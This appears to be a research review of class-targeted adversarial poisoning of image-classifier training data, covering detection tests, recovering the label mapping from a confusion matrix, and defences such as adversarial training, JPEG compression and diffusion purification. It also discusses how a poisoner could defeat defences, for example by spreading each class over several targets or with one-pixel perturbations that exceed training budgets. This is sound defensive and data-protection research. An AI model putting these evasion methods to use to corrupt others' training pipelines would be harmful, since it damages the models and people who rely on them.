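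However, mutual information doesn't capture the kind of error that a class-targeted poison causes. It measures how well one set of features predicts the other, and consistently swapping the classes doesn't change it. If a network gave every clean cat the features of a poisoned dog, and every clean dog those of a poisoned cat, the clean features would still predict the poisoned ones perfectly, but accuracy would be zero. The adversarial poison reduced accuracy further than autoregressive noise did (to 11.21 per cent, against 17.41) with a smaller loss of information (0.125 against 0.150). This is only weak evidence of the gap, because another poison of a different type did as much damage as the adversarial one with an even smaller loss.

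### Networks that become more linear

Liu and colleagues argue that poisons make a deep network behave more like a linear one, which is too simple to learn what objects look like. They call this linearization. A large network's linearity is hard to measure directly, so they measured how much accuracy the network loses under FGSM, a one-step attack that works best when the loss changes almost linearly with the pixels.

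They poisoned half of CIFAR-10 and compared the resulting network with one trained only on the clean half. All eight poisons made the network lose more accuracy under attack. At an attack budget of 1/255, the class-targeted adversarial poison increased this loss by 25.4 percentage points, the most of any method, and their own linear poison increased it by 16.4.

That ranking is a reason to doubt the measure. A linear classifier could hardly exploit the adversarial poison in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, yet by this measure the poison appears to make networks more linear than one designed to do so. The non-robust feature account offers a simpler explanation. A victim that relies on patterns that small perturbations can reverse will be easy to attack with such perturbations, whether or not it has become linear.

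The linear poison also fits that account better than its name suggests. Liu and colleagues train a linear classifier on clean photographs and optimise a perturbation $\delta$ so that the classifier assigns $\delta$ itself to the picture's true class. They subtract $\delta$ from the picture, and a second part of the objective makes the classifier unsure of what remains. In effect this is an untargeted attack on a linear crafting model, much like the two-class example above, so a poisoned picture of a dog has less of whatever the classifier uses to recognise dogs. They report that the poison is stronger when the linear classifier has been trained on the photographs than when its weights are random. They attribute this to the poison hiding the picture's content better, but one would also expect it if the poison works partly through real class features, however crude.

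### Parameters that keep learning

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, looked at the training process instead of the finished network. For each layer $l$ with parameters $\theta_l$, they measured how much a small change $v$ to those parameters could alter the training loss:

$$\max_{\|v\| \le \epsilon} \left| L(\theta_l + v) - L(\theta_l) \right|.$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the change to the parameters, not to the image. If the value is close to zero, the loss is flat around the current parameters and training has little gradient to follow. Ye and colleagues set a threshold from a network trained on clean data and counted parameters above it as learnable. Their "unlearnable distance" is the average number of learnable parameters during training on the poison, divided by the number during training on clean data.

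For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the adversarial poison scored 1.639, error-minimising noise scored 0.187, and all the other poisons scored below 0.5. Most poisons soon left the network with little to learn, but under the adversarial poison it kept learning more actively than on clean data. Ye and colleagues describe the network as continually learning "erroneous features", and conclude that adversarial poisons are effective attacks but not truly unlearnable data. This agrees well with Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' experiment, in which the features kept improving.

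The pattern doesn't hold for every network and dataset. On a vision transformer, which lacks the usual convolutional layers, the order reversed, with the adversarial poison scoring 0.584 and error-minimising noise 1.573. On 100 classes of ImageNet, every poison except error-minimising noise scored above 1. The measure seems to depend on the network and the dataset at least as much as on the kind of signal in the poison.

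### A shortcut that clean photographs contain

The injected signals can be both class features and shortcuts, because a shortcut can be either absent or misleading at test time. A faint cat pattern on every picture labelled "dog" therefore counts as a shortcut. The two accounts differ on whether the signal is absent or misleading. A random code is absent from clean photographs, while a class feature is present in them and leads the model to the wrong answer.

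An arbitrary shortcut should leave the victim's accuracy at chance, which is 10 per cent here, while a misleading class feature can push it lower. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' experiments, victims scored 10.03 per cent after training on random class patterns and 7.96 per cent after training on the class-targeted adversarial poison. With 10,000 test images, the standard deviation for random guessing is about 0.3 points, so the choice of test images does not explain a shortfall of two points. Some other laboratories' adversarial poisons left victims above 10 per cent, but this is not evidence that those poisons were arbitrary shortcuts, because a victim trained on a weaker poison can still use some of the visible content.

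The shortcut account best explains why a network relies on the faint signal instead of a clearly visible dog, because the signal is easy to learn and always appears with the same label. It does not explain errors that follow the label mapping, since those errors require a signal that clean photographs also contain.

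## Can a trainer find the fixed label mapping and reverse it?

Someone who trains on a class-targeted poison sees none of the usual signs of a problem. The labels match the pictures, and the training loss falls almost to zero. Testing the finished network on a validation set held back from the same data doesn't help either, because those pictures carry the same kind of perturbation as the rest.

*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with five poisons, including error-minimising and autoregressive noise. The trained networks correctly classified at least 99.98 per cent of held-out poisoned pictures, but only 10 to 15 per cent of clean ones. Adversarial poison was not among the five, but it should behave the same way, because a held-out poisoned picture of a dog carries the same faint pattern as the dog pictures in the training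 set.

A score that high is a clue, since a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 gets only about 95 per cent of new pictures right. People who work with a familiar benchmark would notice the difference, but someone who has scraped a new collection has no such figure for comparison.

### Tests that need no clean pictures

Zhu and colleagues propose two tests for a suspect dataset. The first is to train a linear classifier or a two-layer network on it. Networks this simple fit clean photographs badly, so a good fit suggests that someone has added a signal that is easier to learn. The second is to shift every pixel value up or down by half of the full colour range, which ruins much of the visible content, then train a ResNet-18 on the shifted pictures and test it on held-out ones. They treat the dataset as poisoned if accuracy in either test exceeds 70 per cent. The table shows their results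 for clean data and for an adversarial poison.

| Test | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, poisoned | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, poisoned | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 46.53% | 82.48% | 31.71% | 37.41% | 49.38% | 63.89% |
| Two-layer network | 57.33% | 97.52% | 26.52% | 83.34% | 7.24% | 97.32% |
| Colour shift of −0.5 | 49.08% | 99.96% | 42.15% | 97.56% | 30.63% | 98.85% |
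| Colour shift of +0.5 | 42.12% | 99.20% | 29.02% | 76.02% | 20.28% | 85.22% |

The linear classifier finds the poison in only one of the three datasets, while the other tests find it in all three. In tests of 18 poisons on CIFAR-10, the two-layer network and the downward colour shift each missed a different one, so a trainer who ran both would have caught them all.

Zhu and colleagues call this adversarial poison error-maximising noise, which suggests an untargeted attack, though either kind could produce the victim's clean accuracy of 7.19 per cent. If anything, a fixed target should make detection easier, because a linear classifier fitted class-targeted perturbations better than untargeted ones in earlier experiments by Yu and colleagues.

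The tests may be less reliable than they appear from these figures. In the 2026 experiments by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, the linear fit to adversarially poisoned CIFAR-10 images was low enough for the images to pass as clean. A two-layer network also seemed not to use the perturbations, whereas the two-layer network in the table fitted almost all the poisoned images. The poisons and training routines probably differed, and a trainer can't know in advance which result they will get.

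The threshold is another weakness. It separates poisoned data from three clean datasets that simple networks classify poorly. A linear classifier gets around 90 per cent of ordinary handwritten digits right, so the same test would wrongly flag clean digit data as poisoned.

Diluting the poison also makes it harder to detect. Using the downward colour shift, Zhu and colleagues detected all five poisons they tried when 60 per cent of the pictures were poisoned, but only two at 40 per cent. They did not include adversarial poison in this experiment. A poisoner gains little from dilution, because a victim with that many clean pictures can learn from them.

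### Why detection does not reveal the mapping

These tests assess a dataset as a whole, so they don't pick out individual poisoned pictures. They also can't identify $g$, because they measure only how easily a network fits the labels. Perturbing dog pictures towards "cat" or "ship" could produce the same score.

A better test would not solve the problem, as the two-class model from Tao and colleagues illustrates. In that model, the poison reverses the sign of every faint feature and leaves the robust one unchanged. If the faint features of cats naturally had the opposite sign, clean photographs would have the same distribution as the poisoned ones do now, so no analysis of the pictures and labels could tell the two cases apart. The trainer needs some outside information about the faint features of clean cat photographs.

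Real photographs might be less symmetrical than the model, so an attack could leave traces of its target that a trainer could detect without clean data, given a good enough method. But a few clean photographs with correct labels would make the problem much easier.

### Reading the mapping from a confusion matrix

Suppose the trainer photographs some cats, dogs and ships, runs the pictures through the victim model, and makes a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. The trainer would see the effect of the poison immediately, because the model misclassifies almost every new picture despite its near-perfect validation accuracy.

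The trainer can infer $g$ from the same table. A victim of a class-targeted poison tends to classify clean pictures of class $j$ as $g^{-1}(j)$. If it calls most clean ships "dog", the poisoner probably pushed dogs towards "ship", so $g(\text{dog}) = \text{ship}$. The trainer repeats this for each row. Fowl and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that the victim's confusions match the attack's label mapping, though they used this to explain the poison, not to undo it.

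How many clean pictures this takes depends on how consistently the victim follows the mapping. As an illustration, suppose that 70 per cent of clean pictures in every class get the answer that the mapping predicts, independently of each other, and that the remaining answers are equally likely to be any of the other nine classes. With five pictures of ships, the chance that at least three of them produce the predicted answer is

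$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.84.$$

The predicted answer only has to be more common than any other, so the trainer doesn't need a majority. The table gives the chance of each outcome.

| Clean pictures per class | A majority give the predicted answer | The predicted answer is the clear favourite | It is the clear favourite in all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 93% | 48% |
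| 11 | 92% | 99.7% | 97% |

With 110 photographs in total, the trainer would very probably recover the whole mapping. Because $g$ is a permutation, it can't send two classes to the same label, so if clean ships and clean trucks both seem to come out as "dog", at least one of those readings must be wrong. The trainer can use a standard assignment algorithm to find the permutation that matches the model's predictions on the most pictures, leaving out pictures the model classifies correctly, since $g$ sends no class to itself.

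The 70 per cent rate is invented, and the true rate may be lower. If the fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is translated into a poison, 43.7 per cent of clean pictures get the predicted wrong answer and 16.2 per cent get the correct one. A majority vote would often fail at those rates, but a larger sample would still reveal the mapping. Of 50 clean pictures in a class, about 22 would get the predicted answer, eight would get the correct one, and two or three would get each of the other eight.

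Some mappings are much easier to find, such as the constant shift of three places that Fowl and colleagues used. A trainer who suspects a constant shift has only nine candidates to consider on CIFAR-10, and every clean picture provides evidence about which one is right. Under the assumptions of the table, 11 pictures in total would identify the shift 99.7 per cent of the time. If the poisoner instead uses an arbitrary permutation that moves every one of the ten classes, which is no harder to use, there are 1,334,961 candidates.

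With an arbitrary permutation of 1,000 ImageNet classes, the trainer would need clean examples of nearly all of them, or about 11,000 pictures at 11 per class. In face recognition, the obstacle is different: anyone can photograph a ship, but a scraper may have no clean photographs of a particular private person. In the experiment by Fowl and colleagues, the protected classes were 50 people in a dataset of more than 10,000.

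### Renaming the outputs is equivalent to relabelling the data

Once the trainer knows $g$, the repair seems simple. Whenever the victim answers "dog", the trainer reads the answer as "ship", and likewise for every other class. A clean ship that the victim calls "dog" then gets the right name:

$$g\big(g^{-1}(j)\big) = j.$$

The trainer could also go back to the poisoned pictures, replace each label $y$ with $g(y)$, and train a new network. This sounds like a more thorough cure, but it should give the same result. Let $F(x)_c$ be the probability that the victim gives to class $c$. The renamed network $F^g$ gives that same probability to class $g(c)$:

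$$F^g(x)_{g(c)} = F(x)_c.$$

On a poisoned picture with its new label, the cross-entropy loss of the renamed network is therefore

$$-\log F^g(x+\delta)_{g(y)} = -\log F(x+\delta)_y,$$

which is exactly the loss of the original network with the original label. This holds for every picture, so every network that fits the original labels has a renamed twin that fits the new labels equally well.

Renaming the labels only reorders the rows of the final layer, and random initialisation treats those rows alike. Suppose two networks start out identical except for the order of these rows, and one trains on the original labels while the other trains on the renamed ones. If they see the images in the same order, gradient descent preserves this match at every step. Separate runs would differ only through the usual randomness of initialisation. The trainer can therefore reorder the ten rows of the final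 layer instead of retraining.

### How much accuracy comes back

Because of the equivalence, we can estimate the result of renaming from experiments that relabelled the data. Before renaming, the victim's clean accuracy is the share of pictures it classifies correctly. After renaming, it is the share to which the victim had given the wrong label that the mapping predicts. The top three rows of the table are estimates made this way. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng and colleagues measured both shares directly on a poisoned victim.

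| Experiment | Clean accuracy before renaming | Clean accuracy after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 40.4% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 27.3% | 33.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 16.2% | 43.7% |
| *Learning to Confuse*, handwritten digits | 1.48% | 79.7% |

Renaming would have made the network in the top row less accurate, because its visible features still determined more of its answers than the perturbations did. In the other rows, renaming would have helped, and it would have recovered more accuracy where the poison had done more damage. The two columns can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so a weak poison leaves less for renaming to recover. Four experiments with different attacks and datasets can't establish a general law, but the pattern makes sense because a class-targeted poison works by making the victim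 follow the mapping, and renaming corrects those errors.

By this reasoning, a trainer should recover more than the 43.7 per cent in the third row from the class-targeted poison of Fowl and colleagues, which left a ResNet-18 with 7.25 per cent accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also used a much smaller budget, which is another reason to expect a better recovery here. But Nakkiran's result at 8/255, after only ten attack steps, suggests that a larger budget alone doesn't guarantee one.

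Fowl and colleagues came close to measuring how well reversing the mapping works. Before removing the cat pictures in their experiment on learning without seeing, they trained a network on the full class-targeted poison with corrected labels, which is equivalent to renaming a victim's outputs by $g$. They show the network's predictions on clean pictures as a heatmap but don't report its accuracy.

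Fowl and colleagues' well-known figure of 78.98 per cent for relabelled poison seems to come from the untargeted attack. They published the same relabelling results in their workshop paper, whose method section describes only that attack. The new labels there came from the crafting model's output for each picture, not from a fixed mapping. They don't report a direct test of renaming, so the recovery for a full-strength class-targeted poison remains an estimate.

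Sandoval-Segura and colleagues provide a rough upper limit on the accuracy that renaming the labels could recover. They kept a victim model's existing features and fitted a new last layer to clean pictures, which reached 69.99 per cent for the class-targeted poison. Renaming is one way of changing the last layer, so it can't beat the best possible last layer on the same features. Their fitted layer may fall somewhat short of the best one, but a recovery far above 70 per cent would be surprising.

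Renaming the labels is attractive to a trainer with perhaps a hundred clean pictures, which is enough to work out the mapping but far too few to train a good network. A trainer with thousands of clean pictures would do better to train on those alone.

### Why renaming cannot restore everything

The victim learned one false association and one correct one from the poisoned pictures. With the mapping that Fowl and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the faint dog pattern appeared on birds, so the victim learned to treat it as evidence for "bird". It also learned to treat the visible shape of a dog as evidence for "dog". Renaming the victim's "bird" output to "dog" corrects the faint pattern, but the same reversal renames "dog" to "ship", so the visible shape of a dog now counts as evidence for a ship.

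The same conflict occurs in the fixed-target dataset of Ilyas and colleagues. Both kinds of evidence affect the same ten outputs, so renaming the labels can't separate them.

The two-class model shows how much this costs. With two classes, renaming reverses the sign of every weight in the poisoned classifier, which gives $-1$ for the robust feature and $\eta$ for each of the $d$ faint ones. The accuracy on clean data becomes

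$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\eta^2-1}{\sigma\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right).$$

| Number of faint features, $d$ | Trained on poisoned data | Poisoned, then renamed | Trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80.5% | 19.5% | 85.3% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 92.1% |
| 30,000 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 80,000 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$ as before, and 30,000 faint features, renaming raises accuracy from 15.9 to 84.1 per cent. A trainer who could reverse only the faint weights would get back to 97.7 per cent. The difference of 13.6 percentage points comes entirely from the robust feature, which has the wrong sign after renaming.

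Training a new last layer on clean pictures can do some of that. If some of the victim's internal features respond mainly to visible shapes and others mainly to faint patterns, the new layer can give each feature a weight with the correct sign. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the features separate this way, and estimating thousands of weights takes far more clean data than estimating ten new class labels.

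### Does the trainer need the crafting model?

Fowl and colleagues considered label correction as a defence and rejected it. They argue that the victim would need the crafting model to find the new labels, and could only have that model if they already had the original clean dataset. Someone with the clean dataset has no reason to train on the poisoned one.

For an untargeted poison, this is a strong objection. The trainer can't tell from the label which pattern a picture carries, so they would need a separate correction for each picture. If the attack chose among the nine wrong classes at random, specifying the targets of 50,000 pictures would take about 158,000 bits. A confusion matrix contains only averages, so it can't supply the target for each picture.

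To reverse a fixed mapping, the trainer needs only one correction per class. Identifying which of the 1,334,961 possible permutations was used on CIFAR-10 takes about 20 bits of information, and identifying a constant shift takes just over three. The trainer can get this information from the victim's errors on clean pictures, without the crafting model or most of the clean dataset. The objection still applies to a trainer who has no clean pictures, or none of the classes that matter.

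The requirement may be weaker even for the untargeted attack. Fowl and colleagues note that adversarial examples often transfer between networks, and sometimes between datasets, so a poisoner might be able to craft perturbations without the data to be protected. Transfer could also help the trainer, because a different classifier, trained on clean pictures from another source, might respond to the perturbations much as the crafting model does and supply approximate labels.

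If the mapping is fixed, that classifier could be quite inaccurate and still reveal it. The trainer would run all 5,000 poisoned dog images through it and compare its errors with those it makes on clean dog images. If it predicts "ship" much more often on the poisoned images, that would suggest $g(\text{dog}) = \text{ship}$, even if it gives most of them some other label. This is a proposal, not a reported result, and it works only if the perturbations transfer to the weaker network.

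### What it costs a poisoner to hide the mapping

A poisoner who expects the trainer to try this could give each class several targets. For example, half of the dogs could get a cat pattern and half a ship pattern, while horses share the cat pattern and frogs share the ship pattern. A clean cat then gives the victim evidence for both "dog" and "horse", and a clean ship gives it evidence for both "dog" and "frog". When the victim predicts "dog", the correct label could be either "cat" or "ship", so no fixed translation of "dog" works for both.

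In general, suppose each class has $k$ targets that the poisoner uses equally often, and each target is used for $k$ classes. Renaming can then correct at most one in $k$ of the answers that follow the patterns, because each output can have only one new name. But the patterns also predict the labels less well, which is a disadvantage for the poisoner. With $K$ classes, each pattern carries $\log_2(K/k)$ bits about the label, by the information calculation for different targets.

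| Targets per class | Information, 10 classes | Information, 1,000 classes | Pattern-driven answers that renaming can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 bits | 9.97 bits | 100% |
| 2 | 2.32 bits | 8.97 bits | 50% |
| 5 | 1.00 bit | 7.64 bits | 20% |
| Every wrong class | 0.152 bits | 0.0014 bits | 11% or 0.1% |

With 1,000 classes, using five targets per class would keep about three-quarters of the information and make simply renaming the labels nearly useless. If that information determines how strong the poison is, a poisoner with many classes should choose a few targets for each. None of the comparisons by Fowl and colleagues tests this, since they use either one fixed target per class or whatever classes the untargeted attack reaches.

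With a ResNet-18 victim and a budget of 8/255, their untargeted attack, which has no fixed mapping, was no weaker than the targeted one on CIFAR-10, but it left the victim's accuracy 35 percentage points higher on ImageNet. Feng and colleagues also found that removing the mapping did not weaken their attack with ten classes. Their victim's accuracy on clean digits was 1.48 per cent when each digit had to turn into the next one, and 0.25 per cent without that requirement.

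An untargeted attack may still leave part of the mapping visible. If PGD pushes most dogs towards "cat" because cats are the easiest class to reach, the confusion matrix will show a dominant pairing between the two classes, and renaming the predicted labels to match will recover some of the accuracy.

Even if the attacker deliberately mixes targets, the trainer may still be able to reverse the mapping, but would need more clean pictures than for a vote on ten names. The trainer can look at all of the victim's probabilities instead of just its top answer. In the example with two targets, high probabilities for both "dog" and "horse" would point to a cat, while "dog" and "frog" together would point to a ship. Researchers handle a similar problem in mislabelled data by estimating a transition matrix, which gives the probability that each true class receives each label, and using it to correct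 a network's predictions. Here the trainer would estimate how strongly each clean class activates each output, then look for the class that best explains all the outputs together. Noise in the probabilities would limit this method as $k$ grows.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that poisoned data can't be changed once it is published, so it must withstand future methods as well as current ones. A company could switch to a new mapping for future uploads, but anyone who had worked out the old one could still use it on every picture already copied.

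## Can the poison be neutralised without knowing the mapping?

A trainer can rename the classes only if the poison uses a fixed mapping and the trainer has clean pictures of every class. Other defences don't use the mapping and instead try to keep the network from learning the faint patterns, whichever classes those patterns belong to. The best understood of these defences is adversarial training, which computes new perturbations throughout training.

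### Why adversarial training should work

Tao and colleagues proved that adversarial training puts a ceiling on the damage from any poison within a known budget. The argument is short. Suppose the poisoner changes a dog photograph $x_i$ to $x_i+\delta_i$, with no colour value moving by more than $\varepsilon$. The original photograph is then also within $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned one. An adversary who starts from the poisoned picture and looks for the worst change within $\varepsilon$ could choose $-\delta_i$, which gives the clean photograph back. The worst loss is therefore at least as high as the loss on the clean photograph:

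$$L\big(F(x_i),y_i\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta'\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i+\delta'),y_i\big).$$

Their Theorem 1 makes the same statement about whole distributions. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the clean distribution and $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ a poisoned one within $\varepsilon$ of it, meaning that someone could turn one into the other by moving each image at most $\varepsilon$ and keeping its label. (The formal name for this distance is the ∞-Wasserstein distance.) Then for every classifier $F$,

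$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(F,\mathcal{D}) \;\le\; \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(F,\widehat{\mathcal{D}}).$$

The left side is the ordinary risk, the average loss on clean images. The right side is the adversarial risk, the average of the worst loss within $\varepsilon$ of each poisoned image. Adversarial training lowers the right side, and the left side can't exceed it. The proof makes no assumption about the label mapping, the crafting model or what the perturbations depict.

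The bound assumes that the trainer's budget is at least as large as the poisoner's. If it is smaller, the clean photograph may lie outside the region that the adversary searches, and then the bound fails. The bound still holds when the trainer's budget is much larger, but it becomes loose because the network also has to withstand changes that the poisoner never made.

A trainer who has scraped the data doesn't know the poisoner's budget, but in experiments the trainer's budget didn't have to match it exactly. Tao and colleagues made CIFAR-10 poisons with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and varied the trainer's budget. Clean accuracy was highest at about 0.25, half of what the theorem requires, when the poisons were perturbations towards a fixed wrong class. A budget of about 0.1 was enough when the poison was one random pattern per class. Too large a budget lowered accuracy only slightly.

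The theorem's upper bound may also be too high to guarantee much about clean accuracy, because a network may not reach a low adversarial risk on the poisoned data. Adversarial training lowers that risk only on the training images, using PGD to approximate the worst case, so the trainer still needs the result to generalise to new images.

### What it recovers and what it costs

Fowl and colleagues tested adversarial training and six other defences against their class-targeted poison. The victim was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the poison's perturbation budget was 8/255.

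| Defence | What the trainer does | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Perturbs each image against the current network | 83.01% |
| Differentially private training | Clips the training gradients and adds noise to them | 24.61% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images and their labels | 15.86% |
| Gaussian smoothing | Blurs the images | 11.94% |
| CutMix | Pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels | 10.09% |
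| Cutout | Blanks out part of each image | 8.11% |
| Random noise | Adds noise of the same size as the poison | 6.55% |

Without a defence, the same architecture scored 7.25 per cent on this poison, and 94.56 per cent on clean data.

The failures make sense if the poison is a faint pattern spread over the whole picture and repeated across a whole class. Blanking out a square leaves the rest of the pattern in place. Mixup blends the pattern and the label in the same proportions, so the pattern still predicts the label. Random noise mostly cancels out over thousands of pixels, while the pattern's effect adds up. Differentially private training limits how much any single picture can influence the network, which helps against a few bad examples but much less against 5,000 pictures that all contain the same misleading pattern.

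Adversarial training works where random noise fails because its perturbations point in the direction that most increases the current network's loss. Tao and colleagues found the same contrast with their own fixed-target poison, where accuracy was 17.32 per cent with noise and 84.18 per cent with adversarial training.

The adversarially trained network, with 83.01 per cent accuracy, makes about three times as many errors as one trained normally on clean data. Most of the extra errors come from the defence rather than the poison. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training reached only 85.18 per cent on clean data, one point more than on poisoned data. A variant called FAT did a little better, reaching 87.43 per cent on clean data and 86.05 per cent on poisoned data.

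The non-robust feature account predicts this loss of clean accuracy. Adversarial training discards the false faint patterns, but it would also discard the true ones, which ordinary networks use to classify photographs. In the two-class model, the best robust classifier gives the faint features no weight, so its clean accuracy is 84.1 per cent however many of them there are.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy much more on large datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy falls from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent with adversarial training on clean data, and they expect a poison to lower it further. The training is also slow, because each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. The seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 require roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Still, 48 per cent would be far better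 than the 1.45 per cent that a ResNet-18 reached on ImageNet when trained on the class-targeted poison.

### Adding clean pictures

A trainer who has some clean images can add them to the poisoned training set. Fowl and colleagues varied the proportion of clean images in the set and compared the results with training on the clean images alone.

| Clean share of the data | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, with poisoned rest | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, with poisoned rest |
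|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

When a tenth of CIFAR-10 was clean, adding the poisoned nine-tenths raised accuracy by three points. Clean versions of the same pictures would have raised it by about twelve, so the poison removed roughly three-quarters of their benefit. On ImageNet, the poisoned pictures also raised accuracy slightly when a fifth of the data or less was clean, but they lowered it slightly when half or more was.

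Fowl and colleagues don't describe these poisons as class-targeted, so they are probably untargeted. This matters most for ImageNet, where the untargeted poison is much weaker than the class-targeted one, and class-targeted pictures might add even less.

Tao and colleagues recommend combining clean pictures with adversarial training. On a dataset of house numbers, extra clean pictures improved both ordinary and adversarial training.

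### Compression, augmentation and purification

Later defences try to avoid the drawbacks of adversarial training by changing the pictures. In 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences against many kinds of poison. The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for three of these defences. The synthetic noise is the kind that Yu, Zhang and colleagues built from random codes, without photographs.

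| Defence | Class-targeted adversarial | Error-minimising | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.41% | 18.26% | 22.73% |
| Adversarial training | 82.81% | 69.72% | 81.19% |
| JPEG compression | 81.32% | 78.91% | 79.50% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 20.99% | 89.09% | 67.83% |
| Adversarial augmentation | 66.46% | 82.08% | 85.93% |
| Orthogonal projection | 46.35% | 64.37% | 89.73% |
| Random matrix transformations | 78.24% | 19.49% | 24.68% |
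| Diffusion purification | 86.33% | 82.07% | 84.58% |

JPEG compression and greyscale conversion are among the simple methods known as image shortcut squeezing. JPEG splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave. Faint, fine-grained waves round to zero, and much of an adversarial perturbation apparently disappears with them. Blurring also weakens fine detail, but it hardly helped in the experiments by Fowl and colleagues, possibly because it only makes a pattern fainter, and a network can still learn it if it is consistent.

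JPEG compression takes seconds and needs no clean data. It also probably recovers more accuracy than reversing the mapping could, since replacing the last layer of a poisoned network gave only about 70 per cent accuracy at best. With compression, accuracy was between 78.9 and 81.6 per cent for 11 of the 12 existing poisons that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested. The similarity of these results suggests that the detail lost in compression now limits accuracy more than the poison does.

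Converting the images to greyscale removes most of the error-minimising noise but does nothing against the adversarial poison. The error-minimising noise must therefore depend heavily on colour. Orthogonal projection fits a linear classifier to the poisoned images and removes the directions it relies on. This almost completely undoes the synthetic noise, which encodes the classes linearly, but only partly undoes the adversarial poison. This agrees with the earlier finding that a linear classifier can barely exploit adversarial perturbations once they are mixed with images.

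Adversarial augmentation extends adversarial training to larger changes. For each picture, the trainer makes several altered versions, for instance by shuffling the colour channels, and trains on whichever has the highest loss. These changes disrupt the poison's faint patterns but leave the subject recognisable. The theorem doesn't cover them because they go far beyond the poisoner's budget.

Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, obtained much better results from this defence than Wang, Zhang and colleagues did. They tested an existing version called UEraser, which reached 88.39 per cent accuracy on the adversarial poison with a ResNet-18, 89.10 with a ResNet-50 and 87.5 with a MobileNetV2. With the ResNet-18, UEraser reached 91.93 per cent on clean data, so the poison lowered accuracy by less than four points.

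Part of the gap between the two studies may come from the length of training. Dang and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues list 80 in their general set-up. (The newer method that Dang and colleagues propose scored 80.0 per cent on the adversarial poison. Their table gives exactly the same figure for error-minimising noise, and a second method also has identical scores for the two, so these numbers may contain a copying error.)

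Purification rebuilds the pictures before training. In the diffusion version, the trainer adds noise to each picture, then reconstructs it with a generative model trained to remove noise. The reconstruction keeps the dog but loses most of the faint pattern. This was the most effective defence against the adversarial poison in the table, at 86.33 per cent.

However, someone has to train the generative model on suitable pictures. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) describes a diffusion method that, unlike the similar method AVATAR, doesn't need the unprotected originals. It gave the highest accuracy against every poison and dataset in the paper's comparison, except in one case where compression was 0.6 points better.

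Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a different generative model in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*. It compresses each picture into a code of limited size and rebuilds the picture from that code. They found that limiting the code's size tends to suppress the perturbations. A second component learns an embedding for each class that captures the perturbation, so the trainer can separate it from the picture.

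These tests don't cover the case where the class-targeted poison does the most damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments on 100 ImageNet classes, but they did not include an ordinary class-targeted adversarial poison.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Most of these experiments train a network from random parameters, but in practice people often start from one already trained on other images. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that starting from a pretrained network is enough to defeat many poisons. The experiments fine-tuned a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. With error-minimising noise, clean accuracy was 61.82 per cent, compared with 16.42 per cent for a network trained from scratch. With another poison, TUE, it was 82.72 per cent, close to the 84.10 per cent from the same procedure on clean data. One poison,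 GUE, still held accuracy to 23.17 per cent.

They then replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and accuracy fell steadily. Their explanation is that a pretrained network relies less on the shortcut because it already has features for visible shapes and can connect them to the labels immediately.

The six poisons tested did not include class-targeted adversarial poison, which might be harder to neutralise. A network pretrained in the ordinary way should already respond to non-robust features as well as visible ones, so it could use a false cat pattern as readily as the visible dog. It could not use an arbitrary code as readily. This is a guess based on the mechanism, but it would be easy to test.

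Li, Xu and colleagues also built a poison that survives pretraining. They optimised each class's perturbation to make a pretrained network predict that class even on pictures of other classes, so the perturbation has to outweigh the visible content. The fine-tuned network reached only 14.40 per cent accuracy. JPEG compression at medium quality barely helped, but the lowest quality they tried raised accuracy to 68.08 per cent. Clean pictures compressed that heavily gave 73.95 per cent, so the defence worked mainly by discarding detail that was also useful for training.

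### Poisons that survive adversarial training

Theorem 1 limits how a poison can survive adversarial training. One way is to make a change outside the trainer's budget. The one-pixel shortcut method changes a single pixel in each picture by a large amount. People hardly notice the change, but it exceeds an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, and adversarial training reached only 40.28 per cent accuracy in tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

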